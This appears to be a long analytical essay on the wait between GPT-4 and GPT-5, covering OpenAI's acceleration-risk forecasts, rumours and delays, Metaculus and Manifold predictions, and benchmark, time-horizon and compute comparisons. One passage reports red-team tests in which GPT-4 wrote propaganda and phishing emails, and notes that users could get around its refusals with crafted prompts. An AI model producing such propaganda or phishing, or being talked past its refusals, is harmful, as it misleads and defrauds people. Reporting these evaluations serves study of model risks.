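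OpenAI also worried that the release might make other developers feel they were in a race, leading them to cut back on safety and release more powerful systems sooner. It called this acceleration risk and gave it as one of the reasons for the six months of preparation.

To estimate the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changes to the launch, such as a different date, communications strategy or way of selling access, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The changes they predicted would reduce acceleration included delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

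OpenAI did not take the extra six months and does not explain why in the system card. It describes the launch in general terms as a balance between limiting risk, allowing beneficial uses and learning from how people use the model. OpenAI argued that recent releases had shown the limits of avoiding publicity, particularly when a product makes a new ability easy to use. It named no examples, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fits the description.

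It's hard to know how much weight the forecasters' advice deserved. OpenAI called the method experimental, published no probabilities, and did not say how many forecasters it consulted or which signs of acceleration they considered. The forecasts also can't be scored in the usual way, because they compared a launch in March 2023 with one about six months later, and only the March launch happened. Even if competitors did speed up afterward, nobody can observe how fast they would have moved if GPT-4 had launched later.

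In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's international effect would most likely come through greater demand for competing products in other countries.

### Persuasive and misleading text

OpenAI predicted that GPT-4 would write more persuasive and misleading text than GPT-3. It based this prediction partly on earlier research, which had found GPT-3's political appeals nearly as effective as those written by people.

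OpenAI had experts try to use GPT-4 for propaganda. They found that it could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. It produced plausible suggestions when asked how to set two factions of a group against each other, and it wrote realistic messages to a target when given personal details about them. It could write in favour of autocratic governments in several languages, and it picked up subtle hints in a prompt about which side the user was on. The experts also found that its invented facts made it less useful to propagandists where accuracy mattered.

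The results were more mixed for phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into handing over information or access. GPT-4 wrote convincing emails when it had enough background on the target, but struggled to compile lists of targets or use recent information. The experts did not consider it a ready-made improvement on existing tools.

The experts judged what GPT-4 wrote, but OpenAI reports no measured comparison with GPT-3, such as an experiment in which readers saw messages from both models and then gave their opinions. OpenAI chose its published examples to illustrate problems, and most of its discussion of risk concerns an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards. The released version refused more requests, but users could still get around its refusals with carefully written prompts. The system card also leaves out custom fine-tuning, which had made GPT-3's slanted news stories consistent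 in CSET's tests two years earlier.

OpenAI gave one reason to think that a better model could mislead people more even if its arguments were no stronger. People who find a model reliable on subjects they know may stop checking it on subjects they don't, so its remaining errors can do more harm. GPT-4 made fewer factual errors than GPT-3.5, scoring 19 percentage points higher on OpenAI's own tests of factual accuracy. But OpenAI thought GPT-4's false statements were often more believable than those of earlier models, because they came in an authoritative tone and among accurate details. It also called for more research on persuasion.

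## The 29-month wait for GPT-5

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so people reasonably wondered what else it was training unannounced. On 10 February 2023, a month before GPT-4's launch, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley wrote that "GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs", as Boughedda reported in *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity* (2023). GPUs are the graphics processors on which developers train models, and the analysts valued the 25,000 at about $225 million, or $9,000 each.

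Their note was about how much the chipmaker Nvidia would make from ChatGPT. They based the claim about GPT-5 on Nvidia's sales of graphics cards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Sales figures can show that somebody bought many processors, but not which model the buyer is training on them. The claim still reached Twitter within three days, according to LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2023).

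On 27 March, Siqi Chen shared a rumour that OpenAI would finish training GPT-5 in December. Chen (2023) wrote "i have been told" and named no source. *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* reported that he later denied having meant there was a consensus at OpenAI, but by then the December date was circulating.

### The pause letter and Altman's reply

Five days before Chen's post, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to avert threats to human existence, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if developers would not agree. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety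 rules, which outside experts would audit.

The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with "propaganda and untruth". They also wanted governance measures such as watermarking to help people tell synthetic content from real. These measures take time to build, so the date of the next model mattered to anyone who shared the concern.

Altman responded on 13 April, speaking by video to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*.

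He added that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out. Gizmodo pointed out that this was hardly reassuring, because a company can make its technology more capable without raising the version number. In late March, for example, OpenAI had released a plug-in that let GPT-4 browse the internet.

Altman repeated the denial over the next two months. On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. In June he told an audience in India that the company was "nowhere close" to starting. OpenAI applied to trademark "GPT-5" on 18 July, and on 13 November Altman confirmed to the Financial Times that the company was working on the model, according to the Wikipedia article *GPT-5*.

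These denials mostly fit what journalists learned later. The exception is a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Techzine's *Too little data in the world to fuel GPT-5*, that OpenAI had been developing GPT-5 for more than 18 months. OpenAI must therefore have begun by about June 2023, when Altman was telling his audience in India that the company could not yet start concrete work. The two accounts are compatible if the Journal was counting early research. In April and May, Altman had denied only that OpenAI was training the model.

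### Orion, the model that was meant to be GPT-5

In 2024 the expected date moved to the summer. Ars Technica reported that sources expected OpenAI's next major model in the middle of the year, and the Journal's sources said that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, expected the same. In April Altman told Stanford students he could say "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4.

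OpenAI's code name for its next large model was Orion. *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said OpenAI had originally meant to release it as GPT-5. Most of what is known about the project comes from anonymous sources, including these two, but several news organisations reported much the same story. OpenAI did at least two large training runs, each lasting several months. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) puts the cost at roughly half a billion dollars per run.

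The results disappointed OpenAI's researchers. Orion was better than GPT-4 at some language tasks but not much better at programming or mathematics. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble with their own next models, so bad management at OpenAI was probably not the only cause.

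The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* relays two explanations from the technology publication The Information. OpenAI was running short of high-quality text from the web, and some changes to pre-training that helped small models stopped helping as the models grew. The second problem undermines the method OpenAI had used to predict GPT-4's loss, which relied on small and large models responding to training in the same way. If a change improves only small models, small test runs will make the large run look more promising than it is.

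In late October 2024, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December. It also reported that researchers had celebrated the end of training in September and that Microsoft was preparing to host the model as early as November (Neowin, *Sam Altman slams "fake news" about OpenAI's next big model*, 2024). Altman called the story "fake news" but did not say which part was false (Digital Trends, 2024). OpenAI then said that it would not release Orion that year and had not decided whether to call it GPT-5 (The Decoder, *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year*, 2024).

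OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, which most of its customers were then using, and had not decided whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers in the long term. When Kahn asked whether OpenAI had failed to build a model good enough for the name GPT-5, a spokesperson replied only that the company was still improving both its GPT models and its reasoning models.

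### A different GPT-5

Two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Altman published a new plan, which Willison (2025) reproduced. GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without built-in reasoning. GPT-5 would be a system that combined several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3, and automatically adjusted how long it spent reasoning about each question. OpenAI no longer planned to release o3 separately. Asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would arrive, Altman answered "weeks / months".

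On 4 April he reversed part of the plan, saying OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, within a couple of weeks, and GPT-5 "in a few months". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quotes his three reasons: OpenAI had found that it could make GPT-5 much better than it first thought, the parts were harder to combine than expected, and it wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand.

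Altman called the first reason the most exciting. But two people involved in developing o3 told The Information that the model lost most of its published gains when OpenAI turned it into a version that could chat with customers. The publication's sources also said that as late as June, OpenAI considered no model in development good enough to be called GPT-5.

The Verge reported on 24 July 2025 that GPT-5 could arrive as early as August, and Altman had said the week before that it was coming "soon" (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI's most capable AI model, GPT-5, may be coming in August*). OpenAI announced and released GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them.

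Not everyone accepted the name. The computer scientist John Licato told Krietzberg, in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, that OpenAI should have called it GPT-4.2.

### How the forecasts changed

Metaculus is a website that combines people's probability estimates for future events into a single forecast. Its question *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023) opened the day after GPT-4's launch and closed on 31 December 2023, so the last forecast shows what people expected at the end of that year. The median announcement date was 25 August 2024.

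Later forecasts come from Manifold, a prediction market where traders bet on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the start of each month. Each price serves as a probability. In mid-April 2025, Mantic's *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* listed a 31% chance of release before July, 46% before August, 70% before September and 84% before October. If the probability is spread evenly within each month, these prices give a median and an interquartile range that can be compared with the Metaculus figures.

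| Date of forecast | Source | 25% point | Median | 75% point | GPT-5's release compared with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | Metaculus | 18 May 2024 | 25 August 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 347 days later |
| Mid-April 2025 | Manifold, interpolated | About 22 June 2025 | About 6 August 2025 | About 12 September 2025 | About 1 day later |
| Last forecast before the release | Metaculus, main question | 30 July 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 7 days earlier |

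At the end of 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected GPT-5 in about eight months, but it took 19. The release came almost six months after their interquartile range ended on 10 February 2025. They had still given a 25% chance to a release after that date, including 6.3% to one after 15 May 2026. Metaculus had paired the forecast with a question about whether an attempted deepfake would make major news in 2023, but this probably made little difference, since a deepfake is unlikely to have affected OpenAI's schedule.

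By December 2024, Manifold's traders had become much more cautious. They gave GPT-5 a 10% chance of release before February 2025 and 15% before March, according to Mantic. The main correction therefore came during 2024, the year the summer date passed and journalists reported Orion's problems.

The April 2025 forecast is the most impressive of the three because its median was almost exactly right nearly four months in advance. But one accurate median could easily be luck, and the traders had help from Altman, who had said "in a few months" days earlier.

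The last forecast on Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) combined predictions from 1,229 people and was off by a week. It deserves less credit for this accuracy because newspapers had already been reporting for two weeks that the launch would come in August. The forecast also put a quarter of its probability on dates before 30 July, which had passed by the time OpenAI released the model, so some forecasters had probably stopped updating their predictions.

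Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which averages accuracy over a question's whole life rather than measuring only the final forecast. A forecaster who treated every date in the question's range as equally likely would score roughly zero. The community scored 7.0 on the main question and −3.1 on the one that closed in 2023. So for most of the wait, its forecast was little better than spreading probability evenly over three years.

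### Projecting the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4

In mid-2024 a forum user called dogesator used a simpler method, adding the roughly 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to GPT-4's launch date to project a December 2025 release. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4, about four months earlier than dogesator projected. Metaculus forecasters had predicted a date almost a year too early, but they made their forecast about six months before dogesator did and had less information.

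Other users objected that OpenAI faced more competition than in 2020 and had many more employees, and one expected GPT-5 in early 2025 or sooner. dogesator conceded that the gap was "just one data point" and gave more weight to other evidence. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had suggested that models would reach PhD level in some fields in about a year and a half, and Nvidia would not be making its next processors in large numbers until 2025. But the same post predicted that GPT-4.5 was only a few months away, and OpenAI did not release it until the following February.

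Adding an earlier gap does not help much. OpenAI announced GPT-3 about 15 months after GPT-2, which gives two gaps, of 15 and 33 months. Forecasters could do several sensible things with those numbers:

| Assumption about the next gap | Length | Predicted release of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the two | 24 months | March 2025 |
| The same as the last one | 33 months | December 2025 |
| Longer by another 18 months | 51 months | June 2027 |
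| Longer by the same ratio, 2.2 times | 73 months | April 2029 |

The predictions are four years apart, and two gaps are too few to tell which assumption is right. Even the length of the first gap is debatable, since it shrinks to six months if we count from the release of the full GPT-2. At the time, dogesator believed that the gap had never shortened from one generation to the next. That would have favoured the later dates, but GPT-5 came after a shorter gap than GPT-4 did.

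Two past gaps are weak evidence for how long the next will be. If all the gaps come from the same unchanging process, the third is equally likely to be the longest, the shortest or the middle one of the three, so it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. With n past gaps, the chance that the next one falls between the shortest and the longest is (n − 1)/(n + 1). Raising that chance to 90% would take 19 past gaps, or 38 years at two years per generation.

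Assuming that the process stays the same is also unrealistic. By dogesator's count, GPT-2 had 5 authors, GPT-3 had 31 and GPT-4 had about 180. OpenAI built GPT-5 by a different method from all three.

### Which model came after GPT-4

All these forecasts concern a model named GPT-5. Forecasters could have asked several other questions about when a successor to GPT-4 would arrive.

| Question | Model | Released | Months after GPT-4 |
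|---|---|---|---|
| When will OpenAI first update GPT-4? | Revised GPT-4 | June 2023 | 3 |
| When will any model pass GPT-4 on the ECI? | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 |
| When will OpenAI release a reasoning model? | o1-preview | September 2024 | 18 |
| When will OpenAI release the model it first meant to be GPT-5? | Orion, as GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 23 |
| When will OpenAI release a model called GPT-5? | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 |

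Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 is well within Epoch AI's margin of error. The o1-preview model was an early version of o1, which OpenAI released in full that December.

The signatories of the pause letter were concerned with something close to the second question, because they objected to any system more powerful than GPT-4, whoever made it. A six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have ended that September, more than five months before Claude 3 Opus appeared. The pause would still have mattered if Anthropic was training the model during those months, because the signatories wanted to stop training rather than releases.

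OpenAI alone released GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 during the wait for GPT-5, so the delay did not give people extra time to prepare for more capable models.

### Why the forecasts missed

GPT-5 came out 347 days after the median date forecast in 2023. OpenAI had released Orion, the model it originally planned to call GPT-5, 186 days after the median. If it had kept that name, the forecast would have been about six months early, and the release would have fallen only 17 days outside the interquartile range. The other 161 days passed because OpenAI judged Orion not good enough for the name and gave it to a system built differently. To predict the actual date, forecasters in 2023 would have had to foresee a disappointing training run, a change of method and a branding decision.

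Forecasters could have foreseen some of the delay, however. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI would not start training GPT-5 before mid-November 2023. Four months of training, plus the seven months that GPT-4 spent between training and release, would have put GPT-5's release in mid-October 2024, seven weeks after the Metaculus median. Even that date assumes that OpenAI started training as soon as possible and succeeded at the first attempt. OpenAI might have prepared GPT-5 for release faster than GPT-4, but forecasters needed some reason to expect that.

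Altman's statements about timing held up better than outsiders' claims, although he had an obvious motive to play down GPT-5 while thousands of people were demanding a pause. He was apparently right in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, whereas Morgan Stanley's analysts and Chen were wrong. After he said "weeks / months", GPT-4.5 came out in 15 days and GPT-5 in just under six months. After he said "a few months", GPT-5 came out in four.

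Altman's statements about methods and quality were less useful to a forecaster. At the MIT event in April 2023, he also said that the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve them "in other ways" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). OpenAI then spent much of the next two years on Orion, a giant model, before turning to other methods. Altman also claimed "scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be much smarter than GPT-4 in the same year that the model intended to be GPT-5 fell short.

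Different rules for settling the forecast could also have changed the result. On 12 February 2025, Altman publicly described GPT-5 and said that OpenAI would release it. On a loose reading, that was an announcement, only two days after the end of the 2023 forecast's interquartile range. Metaculus counted the launch on 7 August. It resolved a separate question, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), at the same minute, because OpenAI announced the model and opened it to all users on the same day.

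Manifold's stricter access rule required GPT-5 to be available to the general public, free or paid, in at least four of nine listed countries. A release limited to selected companies, as The Verge had expected for Orion at first, would not have counted.

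## How much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and many reviewers found it disappointing. New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing down, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected these verdicts and argued that they were greatly exaggerated. Epoch AI also disagreed, finding dramatic gains over GPT-4 that were comparable to GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.

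Much of the dispute was about which model to compare GPT-5 with. It seemed a small improvement over the best models of July 2025 but a very large one over GPT-4 as it was in March 2023.

### The case for a small step

The forecaster Peter Wildeford called GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence" in his newsletter review *GPT-5*. In independent tests, GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at repairing software and about level with Google's and xAI's models on PhD-level science questions. It did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests models, noticed no improvement in its mathematics.

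But Wildeford did not think progress was slowing. He had predicted that METR would measure a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, so he concluded that GPT-5 was on trend. The result counted only against the idea that reasoning models would improve extremely fast in 2025, which was popular after OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024.

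OpenAI's own scores, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), show why the choice of predecessor matters so much.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| τ²-bench, telecom customer service | 34.0% | 58.2% | 96.7% |
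| τ²-bench, airline customer service | 56.0% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| FActScore, rate of false statements (lower is better) | 6.7% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart in April 2025, yet on the first three tests the gap between them is much larger than the gap between o3 and GPT-5. The main difference is that only o3 reasons before answering. People who already used o3 therefore had most of the improvement four months before GPT-5 came out.

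OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5 made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3. Comparing it with o3 makes the improvement look larger, because o3 made far more errors than GPT-4.1. On OpenAI's two other tests of factual accuracy, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were about equal.

### Epoch AI's comparison of generations

Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, had compared whole generations. He told Obsolete that GPT-4 had raised the score on MMLU from 44% to 86%, and that GPT-5 had added only a few points. On the programming test HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%.

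GPT-5 could not have repeated GPT-4's gains on either test, because GPT-4's scores were already too high. The HumanEval result looks better when measured by the failure rate, which fell by four-fifths, from 33% of the problems for GPT-4 to 6.6% for GPT-5.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by using different tests for each generation. To compare GPT-3 with GPT-4, it chose benchmarks that AI researchers widely cited between the two releases, especially those GPT-3 had struggled with. It did the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5, then subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's in percentage points. It aimed to capture progress as people perceived it at the time.

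This method can show that both steps were large, but it can't reliably show which was larger. A test on which the older model scored poorly always has room for a big gain. Researchers also tend to replace tests that models have mastered with ones that current models fail, so gains on the popular tests are likely to look large in any period. Epoch AI itself called the approach naive and said that comparing progress across several benchmarks was difficult and subjective.

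Epoch AI also lacked some scores for the original GPT-4. It used the June 2023 version instead on two tests, and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on a third. It treats the resulting gains as a loose lower bound, which assumes that the later versions were at least as good as the original. This assumption is reasonable for GPT-4 Turbo but less certain for the June version, which scores lower on Epoch AI's capabilities index (121.9, against 125.8 for the original), although the margins of error overlap widely.

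Where a direct comparison is possible, the difference is large. Obsolete reports that GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65%. OpenAI reported a higher score for GPT-5, 74.9%, partly because it left out 23 of the 500 problems, which would not run on its systems. Counting those as failures lowers the score to about 71.5%, and different test set-ups probably explain the rest of the gap. On any of these figures, GPT-5 scored more than 60 percentage points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, which is newer than the original GPT-4.

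GPT-5 was also much cheaper to use. By Obsolete's figures, processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. The lower price helps anyone who wants to produce text in bulk, whatever the text is for.

### Time horizons and their revisions

Time horizons have no maximum score, so they can be used to compare GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 with GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4. Using METR's 2025 figures, Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The horizons were about nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

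The second step was smaller than the first but took less time, so on these figures progress had not slowed down. The first was a 36-fold increase (5.2 doublings) over 33 months, or one doubling every 6.4 months. The second was a 25-fold increase (4.6 doublings) over 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. Both are close to the seven-month doubling time since 2019 reported in the March 2025 version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

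In January 2026, however, METR (2026) measured both GPT-4 and GPT-5 again and got quite different values.

| Model | Old horizon in minutes (95% interval) | New horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |

The ratio between the two models' results rose from about 25 to 61 after METR revised its task suite, though the models themselves had not changed. METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, revising 53 of the old ones and removing 15. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR thinks the new suite has a slightly different spread of difficulty. Both new results lie within the old margins of error, but the ratio grew because GPT-4's result fell and GPT-5's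 rose.

METR then found a mistake in its own calculations, which METR (2026) explains in detail. It models a system's chance of completing a task as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's procedure for estimating h and β penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow.

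If a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, its curve falls to 50% at two hours when β is 1, but at 2 hours 50 minutes when β is 0.8, because the curve is shallower. The strongest models were the most affected because the suite has few tasks long enough to establish how their success rates fall as tasks get longer.

METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, GPT-5's would be 49 times as long as GPT-4's. The ratio could be slightly lower still, because the mistake had tended to shorten weak models' horizons.

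All these ratios show a very large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they don't establish whether it was larger than the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR did not measure GPT-3 on the new suite. Comparing GPT-3's nine seconds on the old suite with GPT-4's 3.5 minutes on the new one would make the earlier improvement only 23-fold, which reverses the order, but that calculation mixes two tests. Even on the old suite, the difference between 25 and 36 is small relative to the error bars, which according to METR (2026) have typically been about a factor of two in each direction. The error bars are only somewhat narrower when METR compares models with each other.

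Time horizons may also exaggerate progress on ordinary work. A program can score METR's tasks, and METR found that models do substantially worse when the scoring considers their work as a whole. Wildeford pointed out that reasoning models are easiest to train on the same kind of task, with answers that are easy to check. In his experience, GPT-5's writing got worse when it reasoned for longer.

Later evidence supports this concern, though it is about newer models. In November 2026 METR published another revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than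 people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests.

A 25-fold or 61-fold increase in time horizon is good evidence that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 at well-defined technical work, but weak evidence about tasks such as writing an essay or winning an argument.

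### A step spread over ten records

This table shows the improvement from one model to the next on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It lists GPT-4 and every later model that set a new record, up to GPT-5, with Epoch AI's scores and dates.

| Model | Developer | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 |
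| GPT-4 Turbo (revised) | OpenAI | April 2024 | 127.3 | 117–130 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128.3 | 118–131 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | 132.3 | 125–134 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.4 | 131–138 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | April 2025 | 144.0 | 141–146 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144–149 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 148.8 | 147–154 |
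| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |

The record rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nine other record-setting models accounted for about 95% of that rise before GPT-5 added just over one point. The overall rise is clear, but many of the individual gains are smaller than the margins of error, so the exact order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

GPT-3.5 scores 118.6, so people who moved from it to GPT-4 in March 2023 gained about seven points in a day. GPT-5's launch was therefore a much smaller event than GPT-4's, even though GPT-5 led GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 led GPT-3.5.

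The index is less helpful for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because Epoch AI does not list a score for GPT-3. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with more post-training, scores 104.6, which is 21 points below GPT-4. GPT-3 would probably have scored lower. InstructGPT's margin of error runs from 80 to 112, so we can say only that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looks roughly similar in size to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

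Obsolete attributes the change to competition. OpenAI had no real rival when it launched ChatGPT, and it already had a much better model waiting. By 2025 companies were releasing record-breaking models almost every month, and people compared each one with the best alternative available. OpenAI's choice of names made the effect stronger. Wildeford thought that o1 should have been called GPT-5, and o1 made the largest single gain in the table, which gives his view some support.

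The impression that GPT-5 was a small step spread beyond technology reviewers. Obsolete reports that two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". An official who judges progress by comparing each new model with the last will keep seeing small steps, even when they add up to a large change over two years.

### The acceleration of 2024

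The record index score in the table also rose faster over time, by 6.5 points in the 14 months after GPT-4's release and by 17.7 points in the next 14 and a half months.

Epoch AI tested for a change of pace using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 that had set a record and fitted a line with one bend:

ECI = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T)

In this equation, t is the date, T is the date of the bend, and a is the starting level. The record rises by b points a year before the bend and by b + d afterwards. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for T and kept the one that best fitted the data, 8 April 2024. The rate went from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it, an increase of about 85%, or about 90% in Epoch AI's summary.

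A line with a bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI used two standard tests that penalise extra complexity. The bent line scored better on both, with odds of about 6 to 1 in its favour on one of them. To see how much the result depended on particular language models, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore fairly strong, but its size and date are uncertain. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

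Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, a few weeks after the interval for the bend ends. But the two parts of the fitted line have to meet, so a sudden rise late in 2024 would move the bend earlier. In METR's time horizons, Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024, just after those models appeared.

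The table of records supports the same conclusion, because every record-setter from o1-mini onwards was a reasoning model. But reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Pro gained four points in May 2024, before any of these models existed.

### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than expected

Before GPT-5, each whole-number generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. GPT-5 broke sharply from that pattern, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

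| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | – |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | About 160 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | About 70 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 3 |

OpenAI has not published the last two figures, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 ranges from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the top of that range is far below the 10²⁷ FLOP that the old pattern would have required, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier.

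Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so much more useful that a developer could cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten and still get the same performance.

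Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough figures. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is uncertain because the estimate comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and perhaps built an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and specialised data, which takes time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI chose a smaller model and post-trained it as much as it could.

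GPT-5 was not cheap to develop, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments.

GPT-5 is a problem for forecasts that equate a generation with a fixed multiple of compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold increase takes 34 months. A forecaster who assumed in March 2023 that GPT-5 would need 100 times GPT-4's compute would therefore have predicted a release in January 2026. That is only five or six months after the actual release, even though the compute assumption was off by a factor of about 30.

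GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI with only three times the compute. A forecaster who had known its compute in advance would have wrongly expected a minor update. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so GPT-5's increase in compute was not unusual.

Epoch AI expected compute to become a better guide again. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, so it would soon take up a large share of the training budget, and developers could not keep up that pace for much more than a year. Further gains would then need larger training runs, and Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

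## GPT-6 and the release schedule of 2026

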